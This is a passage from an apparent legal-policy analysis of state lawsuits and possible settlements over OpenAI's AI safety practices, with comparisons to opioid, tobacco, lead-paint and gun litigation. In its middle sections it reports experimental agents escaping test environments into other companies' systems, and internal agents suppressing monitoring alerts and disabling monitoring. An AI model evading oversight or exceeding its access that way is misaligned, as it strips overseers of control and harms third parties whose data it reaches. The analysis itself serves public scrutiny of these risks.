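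His choice makes the MOU look less useful as an enforcement tool, since this was the most serious known failure of OpenAI's testing. No court will interpret the safety committee's powers in this case unless one side raises them. The public would therefore learn little from a California win about whether the MOU is enforceable.

The MOU remains in force, however, and the lawsuit could help Bonta enforce it later. In discovery he can ask for the committee's minutes and its contract with the for-profit company. If those records show that managers hid warnings from the committee, he could try to add a contract claim. The two sides could also settle by amending the MOU and having the judge enter the new terms as an order.

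### Can campaigners stop frontier development?

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have made the broadest request. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to seek a halt to frontier AI development, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

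Suing five companies partly answers the objection that an order against one lab would just help the others. The orders still wouldn't bind a lab that the nonprofits didn't sue, such as a Chinese developer working abroad.

The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's Supreme Court relaxed that requirement for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). An organisation can sue if a practice threatened its existing mission and it spent money responding, not counting money spent on the lawsuit itself. Public Citizen's earlier work on AI may help it meet this test. Unlike Bonta, it could not collect civil penalties even if it won.

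It is harder to identify an unlawful practice that would justify a complete halt. An executive's statement that AI might destroy humanity is evidence that the company knew of a risk, but it does not show that training the next model is unfair to anyone under a particular legal standard. California judges can also decline to apply the unfair competition law when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy that belongs to legislators or regulators, and a request to stop an industry's main research programme could well be such a case.

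OpenAI already made a similar argument in 2025, when it asked a federal court to dismiss a Hawaii lawyer's suit over the "imminent and potentially irreversible" danger of its products. It argued that the case raised a political question, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The nonprofits' suit names specific companies and a state statute, which should make it easier to present as an ordinary legal dispute, but a judge is still far more likely to order a specific precaution than a halt to development.

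### What happened when states called opioids a public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a way to deal with blocked roads, foul water and similar hazards. Lawyers later used it against makers of guns, lead paint and tobacco, with mixed success. Governments then brought thousands of cases over opioid painkillers, in which judges treated the same basic theory differently.

| Case | Result | Main reason |
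|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson | The state's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment in 2021 | Nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product |
| California local governments v. four drug makers | An Orange County judge ruled for the companies in 2021 | The governments had not shown that false marketing caused medically inappropriate prescriptions |
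| San Francisco v. Walgreens | A federal judge held the pharmacy chain liable in 2022 | It filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks, which contributed substantially to the city's opioid crisis |
| Two Ohio counties v. three pharmacy chains | The counties won $650 million in 2022, but Ohio's Supreme Court rejected their legal theory in 2024 | Ohio's product-liability statute had replaced such claims |
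| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, v. three distributors | A trial judge ruled for the companies in 2022; an appeals court revived the case in 2025 | The appeals court disagreed that West Virginia's nuisance law excluded opioid distribution |

Courts that ruled for the companies repeatedly raised two objections. The first is that a manufacturer no longer controls a product after selling it, so the manufacturer cannot remove the resulting hazard. The second is that if judges accepted the theory, almost any harmful product could become a nuisance, and courts could then regulate whole industries.

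Florida will face both. In 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected a nuisance claim against gun makers because they did not control their guns after sale. OpenAI, by contrast, runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change how it responds at any time. But a user still decides what to do with an answer, and OpenAI will argue that the state is trying to turn an ordinary product-liability case into something larger.

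California's claim is in one respect closer to a traditional nuisance claim than the opioid cases were. The experimental agents were running on OpenAI's own systems when they escaped, and OpenAI had not sold them, so the escape was more like a chemical leaking from a plant than a drug being misused after a sale. The *Walgreens* decision, which applied California law, should also help Bonta because it rested on a company's failure to act on warning signs in its own operations.

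California also has an unusually favourable precedent. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. They had to pay to remove the hazard decades after selling the paint, although the court limited the order to houses built before 1951. The companies eventually settled for $305 million.

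The comparison with lead paint and opioids fails on who was harmed. Lead paint was still poisoning children in many homes, and opioids had killed people throughout the communities that sued. OpenAI's best-known victim is a single company, Hugging Face, which found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua. California defines a public nuisance as something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, so Bonta has to connect the various attacks to a wider danger. His argument that future agents could threaten any internet-connected computer is plausible, but he will need technical evidence to show it is more than speculation.

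The opioid companies settled before the courts had resolved these disagreements. Three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion. The distributors also had to create a central system for tracking suspicious orders, with an outside monitor, and Johnson & Johnson had to stop selling opioids in the United States for ten years. Most of the money must be spent on addressing the opioid crisis, a restriction that the tobacco settlement lacked. So an uncertain nuisance claim can produce detailed rules if enough governments bring it and the possible damages are large enough.

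### Would a judge rewrite OpenAI's test procedures?

A judge will not normally issue an injunction to correct something that has already stopped, so each improvement OpenAI makes before trial weakens the case for an order. The company can argue that its changes since July have removed the danger. These include more isolated test environments, stricter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It also paused training of its most capable models in September.

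Bonta has two good answers if OpenAI argues that the problem is solved. First, OpenAI's own findings make that difficult to argue, though it deserves credit for publishing them. In October, it reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, Boone reports, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Second, a voluntary fix offers little assurance once the lawsuit ends.

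Even if the judge accepts that the danger continues, he or she must still specify what OpenAI has to do. Few judges feel qualified to design a secure test environment for a model that nobody fully understands, and the appeals court in the Microsoft browser dispute had similar doubts about judging software design. If the order required only "adequate" safeguards, OpenAI could object, as LabMD did, that it could not tell whether it was complying.

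Judges are much more comfortable with orders about a specific person or action. In April 2026 a woman who said ChatGPT was fuelling her former boyfriend's delusions about her sued OpenAI. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she asked the court to make OpenAI keep him off the service and check that he had not opened new accounts. At an emergency hearing, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until the next hearing, about three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order was easy to obey and a breach would have been obvious.

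California might get around the difficulty by asking the judge to enforce OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. The judge would not have to invent monitoring rules, and OpenAI could hardly call its own rules impossible to follow. But OpenAI can rewrite the framework, so the order would have to include the relevant rules or prohibit weaker ones. OpenAI might also publish vaguer promises to avoid giving regulators the same opportunity again.

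### Free speech and federal law

The First Amendment protects companies as well as people, so OpenAI can argue that its statements about safety were contributions to a public debate and that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech.

California law is unfavourable to the first argument. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that a company's public defence of conditions in its factories could count as commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading. OpenAI's claims about its monitoring are similar factual statements about its own operations. Predictions that AI will benefit humanity are safer because they are hard to prove false.

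Florida's demand that ChatGPT avoid first-person language is more vulnerable to a free-speech defence, since it would regulate how the chatbot expresses itself even in conversations that harm nobody. At an early stage of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the federal judge declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech, but her decision doesn't bind Florida's state courts. California is least exposed to this defence because an order to keep agents out of other people's computers restricts conduct, even though the agents act by writing code.

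OpenAI could also argue that federal law overrides the state's (pre-emption). In September, a federal judge ruled against OpenAI on a related question, sending Florida's suit back to state court after finding that "complete preemption" did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). That doctrine turns a state claim into a federal one when Congress has taken over an entire subject. The ruling decided which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law blocks a particular claim.

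President Trump tried to limit state regulation with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. He also instructed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI companies alter truthful outputs. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on altering outputs to satisfy state law.

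The theory is that a company might deceive its users if a state made it change accurate answers without their knowledge. Even if that is right, it applies poorly to most of these lawsuits, because stopping false advertising or isolating a test from the internet doesn't change any answers. It applies better to the limits Florida has requested on ChatGPT's conversations, as it would to a rule against giving accurate information about methods of self-harm.

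Neither the executive order nor the policy statement can override state law on its own. Congress can, and so can an agency using power Congress has delegated to it, but an executive order directs federal officials and a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law. The FTC Act has no general clause displacing state consumer law, and states have enforced their own versions of the Act for decades. Trump's order also told his advisers to leave child-safety laws out of their proposal for federal legislation, which suggests the administration has little interest in blocking suits about teenagers.

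A new statute would be a much greater threat. If Congress gave one federal agency sole authority over frontier models, OpenAI could ask a court to dismiss California's claims or modify any resulting decree. The cigarette makers' promise to keep following their settlement after later legislation would be worth copying, though such a promise could not preserve a term that Congress had expressly forbidden.

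### What a settlement could realistically contain

The following sketch is an inference from the legal claims and earlier settlements, not a report of negotiations. It assumes that OpenAI would accept duties close to the practices it already says it follows, but would rather go to trial than stop developing models.

| Possible term | Why a state could bargain for it | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
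| Report every loss of control to the attorney general within days, including those during testing | OpenAI disclosed far fewer incidents than it later admitted | It may argue for a narrow definition of an incident |
| Isolate dangerous tests from the internet, with staff on duty who can stop them | California's nuisance claim is about escapes from testing | Technical details will become outdated |
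| Give an independent assessor access to logs and let it report directly to the state | Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information | The assessor may depend on data that OpenAI selects |
| Require the nonprofit's safety committee to approve a restart after a serious incident | The nonprofit is a defendant and already has authority over safety | The committee's members are part-time directors |
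| Support public safety claims with written evidence | All ten states allege some form of deception | OpenAI could respond by saying less |
| Keep age checks and parental controls, and test whether they work | Florida and the eight states focus on young users | Some teenagers will give a false age |

OpenAI would probably also pay a substantial sum, without admitting wrongdoing. It hopes to go public by 2027 and would have to tell investors about any unresolved suit that could change how it builds its products. That gives the states more bargaining power now than they may have after the listing.

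One settlement with all ten states would appeal to OpenAI because it could then follow a single set of rules. The risk for the public is that states concerned mainly with teenagers could give up the testing terms in return for better parental controls or more money. California has the strongest reason to insist on the testing terms and could settle separately in its own court.

If California's settlement were a judgment in San Francisco Superior Court, the judge could keep the power to enforce it and the parties could update the technical rules each year. OpenAI would probably ask for a clause that relaxed its duties if other labs remained free of them. Bonta could instead offer, as the states did with Meta, a clause that made the duties stricter once Anthropic, Google or another competitor accepted the same terms.

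## Is it legitimate to make rules for AI through lawsuits?

If California and OpenAI settled on terms like these, an elected official and a company would have written rules for testing AI models without a vote by any legislature. American scholars have argued for four decades about whether this is a proper way to make rules, mostly in the context of lawsuits over segregated schools, asbestos and cigarettes, and much of that argument also applies to AI.

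### What a settlement leaves undecided

Yale law professor Owen Fiss wrote the best-known attack on settling, *Against Settlement* (1984). He was responding to the Chief Justice and the president of Harvard, who were urging lawyers to negotiate more and litigate less. Fiss argued that a judge's job is to interpret the law and bring reality into line with it, and that the parties can make peace while leaving that job undone. He thought his opponents missed this because they pictured a lawsuit as a quarrel between neighbours, which ends well if the neighbours make peace.

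Part of Fiss's argument concerned unequal wealth. A poor plaintiff may lack the information to predict how a trial would end, need money at once, or be unable to pay for a long case. Each of these lets a rich defendant offer less. Issacharoff and Klonoff (2009), in *The Public Value of Settlement*, answered that the market had since corrected much of this, because large plaintiffs' firms could now finance years of litigation and had won settlements such as the $4.85 billion that Merck paid over its painkiller Vioxx. The writers who sued Anthropic fit this reply well, since potential damages of up to $72 billion gave them great bargaining power, but a single family suing over a death is closer to the plaintiff Fiss had in mind.

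His argument that settlements leave legal questions undecided has held up better. Character.AI settled with Megan Garcia before any appeals court could decide whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. Issacharoff and Klonoff would say that compensating large numbers of people is itself a form of justice. Although a trial doesn't guarantee an answer to such legal questions (the jury in Musk's case got no further than the time limit for suing), it at least offers a chance of one.

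Fiss also predicted that judges would have trouble deciding whether to change a consent decree later, because they never heard evidence about the original danger and can't easily tell whether it has passed. In 1960 a judge had to work out how dangerous the meatpackers in the *Swift* case had been in 1920, which Fiss thought bordered on the absurd. An AI decree would raise this problem much sooner. If OpenAI argued in 2029 that a rule about isolating its tests was obsolete, the judge would have no findings about what went wrong in 2026 unless the parties had filed the evidence with the settlement. Even agreed findings would not satisfy Fiss, because the parties bargain over those too.

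### Going around the legislature

Viscusi (2002), in *Regulation through Litigation*, objected that lawsuits over cigarettes, guns and other products were being used to put financial pressure on companies to accept negotiated policies, with less public input and accountability than ordinary regulation. The usual alternative is rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments. Anyone the final rule affects can challenge it in court.

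*Regulation by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2008) defines the practice more narrowly. The definition covers only cases in which officials or private lawyers sue nearly every important company in an industry, threaten losses too large to risk, and settle for detailed rules about future conduct, so an ordinary enforcement action against one company doesn't count.

One of their main examples involves diesel engines in heavy trucks. Congress had required each new set of emission standards to apply for at least three model years, so that manufacturers could recover their costs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted cleaner trucks sooner. In 1998 it sued all the American makers of these engines, accusing them of programming the engines to run cleanly only under test conditions. It also threatened to withhold approval from the next year's models. A company that fought alone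 could have lost the American market, so they all settled. They paid more than $190 million in penalties and agreed to meet the 2004 standards 15 months early. Trucking firms then rushed to buy the older, dirtier engines before the deadline.

The EPA seems to have escaped a limit that Congress set. But the engines polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and ordinary rulemaking had let that continue for years. Nobody can say how typical the case is. *Process Choice*, a review of the book that grew out of this research, notes how little scholars have studied why regulators prefer one procedure to another.

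By this definition, the state suits against OpenAI are not regulation by litigation, because each targets one developer. The disputes over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, come closer. Tenants accused landlords of using the software to pool confidential data and keep rents high. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), 27 landlords agreed in 2025 to pay a total of $141.8 million and stop sharing such data with RealPage. The Justice Department negotiated similar limits with other large landlords. These agreements resemble a national rule for one kind of algorithm, but they are easier to defend than the diesel settlement because antitrust law already barred competitors from fixing prices.

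California's case against OpenAI is harder to classify. SB 53 excludes safety evaluations from its duty to report incidents, so OpenAI could fairly complain that a settlement requiring it to report them would give Bonta something the legislature left out. But omitting a duty from a statute doesn't guarantee companies that nobody will impose it, and Congress had given the engine makers roughly that guarantee.

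Judges and legislatures can both resist rulemaking by lawsuit. When American cities sued gun makers in the 1990s, judges in Ohio, Connecticut and Florida threw out their cases. According to Reason's *Settlement Option*, the Ohio judge accused Cincinnati of asking the court to "substitute its judgment for that of the legislature." A judge has less chance to object when a company settles first. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed to safety measures that had stalled in Congress. Taylor's *Guns and Tobacco* quotes a lawyer for the cities who boasted, "The legal fees alone are enough to bankrupt the industry." No other major manufacturer joined the deal, and in 2005 Congress shielded gun makers from most such suits.

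### Binding the next official

McConnell (1987) made a different democratic objection in *Why Hold Elections?*, which is that officials can use a consent decree to keep a policy in force after voters have replaced them.

This objection applies best when the government is the defendant. According to City Journal's *Government by Decree*, New York's mayors complained for years that decrees over homeless shelters and other services constrained them, yet every one of them agreed to more. Detlefsen (1995), in *Government Consent Decrees and the Paradox of "Consent"*, adds that officials who sympathise with the people suing them may accept terms well beyond what a court would order. Greve (2005) testified to the Senate in favour of a bill, which Congress never passed, that would have let state and local governments ask to end or change a decree after four years or whenever a new government took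 office. The plaintiffs would then have had to prove that the decree was still necessary.

In the AI cases, the government is the plaintiff and the company takes on most of the duties. A new attorney general who dislikes those duties can usually agree with the company to relax them. Morriss and colleagues thought regulators liked settlements partly because incoming administrations treat litigation as politically untouchable. The FTC's cancellation of Rytr's order suggests that this is no longer true, if it ever was. Fiss had already noted a 1984 case in which the Justice Department backed white employees in Birmingham, Alabama, who were challenging a policy that came from the department's own consent decree.

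McConnell's objection applies more strongly to the claims a state gives up in a settlement. If California released OpenAI from all claims over its testing in return for parental controls, Bonta's successors could not revive those claims. They would have more freedom if the release were narrow, or if the settlement reserved the state's other powers, as the OpenAI MOU does.

### What lawsuits can do that legislatures have not

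Defenders of litigation argue that it can uncover information regulators lack. In her 2007 article *When All Else Fails*, the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that manufacturers know the most about their products' dangers and have good reason to keep regulators ignorant. Plaintiffs can use discovery to get the manufacturers' documents. Luff (2015), in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, likewise found that courts had produced better technical information about tobacco than other institutions had. He also insisted on comparing courts with realistic alternatives, since agencies and markets fail too.

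The Musk trial supports this argument because it gave the public its first real account of how OpenAI's safety committee had used its powers. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control is weaker support, because OpenAI gave Bonta that number before he sued, so a regulator with the power to demand answers could have obtained it without a lawsuit. A settlement can also stop further disclosure unless it requires publication, as the tobacco settlement did.

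A second defence is that lawsuits can prompt legislation. Timothy Lytton argued in *Holding Bishops Accountable* (2008) that suits against the Catholic Church led the press and public officials to see sexual abuse by priests as an institutional failure. Something similar may be happening with chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) describes private suits and state bills increasing together, though the same deaths could have caused both. The resulting statute may also favour the defendants, as it did after the gun cases.

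State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), so it is no longer accurate to say that plaintiffs must act because legislatures won't. The gap in legislation is mainly federal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that federal AI governance consists of executive action and voluntary standards, while the binding rules come from states and sector-specific regulators.

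Federal enforcement of existing law has shrunk as well. Three weeks into President Trump's second term, the federal consumer finance bureau told its staff to stop investigating. New York's attorney general then took up cases the bureau had dropped, according to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) quotes Bonta defending this kind of substitution by arguing that states share jurisdiction with the federal government. That is a good legal argument when a state enforces its own consumer law, but a less persuasive reason to design a national system for supervising AI this way.

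### Would an expert regulator do better?

Recent scholars of AI write more about liability than about settlements. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that tort law, under which people sue over injuries, addresses the core problem directly because it makes frontier developers bear the cost of the risks they create for others. Judges can also apply old principles to new models without waiting for a statute. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) defends this approach against proposals for a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly against the assumption that fast technology needs equally fast lawmaking.

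Weil's argument doesn't necessarily justify negotiated rules. He wants developers to pay for all the harm they cause and choose their own precautions. A settlement may let a company pay less than that in exchange for taking precautions that a plaintiff's lawyer finds easy to describe.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives liability a smaller role. He defends negligence law, which makes careless companies pay, partly because so little else governs frontier models yet. But he calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, and points out that society relies on developers to discover the risks of their models. California's case shows the danger, because OpenAI's own records and admissions are evidence against the company, and a lab that had looked less hard for risks would have less to hand over. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies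 or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

Both men reason mostly from legal principles and incentives. Yu and Hutson (2026) offer some data in *Visible to the Court*, for which they and two colleagues classified 559 federal court opinions involving AI.

| Subject of the dispute | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in legal work, such as filings written by a chatbot | 217 |
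| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Negligent or intentional harm | 38 |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

The researchers started with a category for safety and certification but found no cases to put in it. They also compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents and found a poor match. They concluded that outcomes depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise, and they call the result "piecemeal" governance. Their sample leaves out state courts, where OpenAI faces its most important safety cases, and disputes that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. It therefore understates how much litigation concerns safety, but the general pattern is believable.

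Another objection is that lawsuits are too slow. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and no end in sight. Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled in the first three months of 2026. Wilf-Townsend argues that such growth favours the companies in court, because few judges will upend an industry after investors have committed so much money to it. He prefers agency rules, clear safe harbours, independent auditors and faster court procedures.

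Settling can be much quicker. Anthropic and the authors who sued it agreed on terms within about a year of the complaint. But settling that quickly had the drawback Fiss identified, since no appeals court ruled on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books.

The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* also opposes governing AI through lawsuits, and prefers transparency rules, industry standards and supervised trials of new products. It claims that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in the tort system goes to lawyers and overhead. That claim fits the Anthropic settlement poorly, since the plaintiffs' lawyers received less than 7% of the fund, although this excludes Anthropic's own legal bills.

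*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) takes the most sensible position, that different harms need different systems, some of them made by legislatures. Courts already know how to judge a false advertisement or a careless response to a suicidal teenager. Supervising unreleased models takes continuous access and technical staff, so a regulator would have a large advantage over courts there, though it would still be exposed to changes of administration, as the FTC was.

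### Who is absent, and can one state decide for everyone?

A settlement over a widely used AI system affects far more people than those who negotiate it. In 2025 the court in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence. Those users had a privacy interest in the conversations but were not parties to the case. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* (2025) warns that courts are taking on a regulatory role through such orders. The legal rule that parties cannot impose duties on outsiders gives little protection here, because an order addressed only to OpenAI still changed what happened to other people's conversations.

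A legislative hearing lets outsiders speak before lawmakers decide the terms, while critics of the OpenAI MOU had no draft to comment on. Legislatures also leave people out, though, and teenagers cannot vote for either a legislator or an attorney general.

The same MOU shows how one or two states can influence AI beyond their borders. OpenAI is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so terms that California negotiates over training would affect users everywhere, though only Californians can vote Bonta out. Effects on other states alone don't make such terms illegal. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold there, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A company that signs a settlement has also agreed to its terms, and Congress can override them.

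The stronger worry is that states will make incompatible demands. One might require a chatbot to intervene in a conversation that another wants it to leave alone. Joint settlements reduce this risk and represent more voters. Whitford and Miller (2026) report in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* that Meta's August 2026 deal over young users included 52 attorneys general, from states and other jurisdictions, and that Colorado's attorney general called chatbots "a comparable concern".

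### Do fees, ambition or large companies distort the bargain?

States often hire private lawyers for big cases and pay them a share of any money recovered. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, complained that many of the lawyers in the gun suits were major political donors. Even an honest lawyer paid this way has a reason to prefer cash to a rule requiring testing. In 2010 California's Supreme Court allowed local governments to use such lawyers in the lead paint case, as long as government attorneys kept control of the case, including any settlement. An AI settlement could go further and pay outside lawyers a fixed fee for their work on safety terms.

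Political ambition is harder to control. Christine Gregoire, who led the tobacco negotiations as Washington's attorney general, later became governor. Florida asked for its injunction against OpenAI five weeks before the state elected an attorney general, while California sued about two weeks after its own election. These dates prove nothing about motive, and elections also make these officials accountable. Gibson Dunn cites a count of at least 115 suits by Democratic attorneys general against the second Trump administration, which shows how partisan the office can be. The AI suits are less partisan, since Republican-led Florida and Democratic-led California are both suing OpenAI. A more practical danger is that an official will accept a large payment and weak safety terms because the payment brings better publicity.

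Critics disagree about whether settlements help or hurt established companies. Cigarette wholesalers said the tobacco settlement protected the big manufacturers, but Morriss and colleagues point out that those manufacturers lost some market share to firms outside the settlement. For AI, much depends on the fixed costs a settlement imposes. If every developer had to hire an assessor for $20 million a year, the fee would be about 0.1% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that Wilf-Townsend reports for Anthropic, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million.

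A settlement with OpenAI would not impose that cost on the start-up, but the start-up could face it later if attorneys general treat OpenAI's terms as the minimum for everyone they sue. Attorneys general could avoid this by tying the expensive duties to the size of a company or the capability of its models.

### Which safeguards would help?

| Safeguard | Example | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
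| Public comment | The 2002 Microsoft decree | Let outsiders point out weak or harmful terms before they take effect | The parties can ignore the comments |
| Fairness hearing | The Anthropic settlement | Let a judge question the lawyers, cut their fees or refuse approval | The judge cannot add terms |
| Published terms | OpenAI's MOU | Let outsiders check for breaches | Related contracts may stay private |
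| Expiry date | Meta's housing settlement | Stop an outdated rule from lasting indefinitely | A useful duty can lapse too |

Publishing the terms takes the least effort of these and is the hardest to argue against. A company may need to hide details that would help hackers, but it can do that with narrow redactions. Comment periods and hearings take more time, and Fiss doubted that they achieved much. He wrote that the Tunney Act gives judges almost no guidance on what the public interest requires. In a class action, judges compare the settlement with a judgment they can only imagine, while both sides' lawyers defend the deal.

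Someone therefore needs to argue against a proposed AI settlement. A judge could appoint an independent expert to criticise it, much as the bankruptcy court ordered an ombudsman to examine the sale of Character.AI's data. If the deal involves no court, the attorney general could publish a draft for 30 days and explain which stronger terms the state considered and why it dropped them. That would have delayed the OpenAI restructuring only slightly, since California's review had already lasted about a year and a half.

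Expiry dates should depend on the type of provision. Four years, the period in the bill that Greve supported, is a very long time for a rule about how to test a model, but it may be far too short for a nonprofit's right to appoint a company's directors. A settlement could have its technical rules expire early and keep the control rights in force until a court or a public review ends them.

Notice and comment should also apply when the parties agree to weaken or end a deal. The FTC could skip this step with Rytr, and the OpenAI MOU does not require it.
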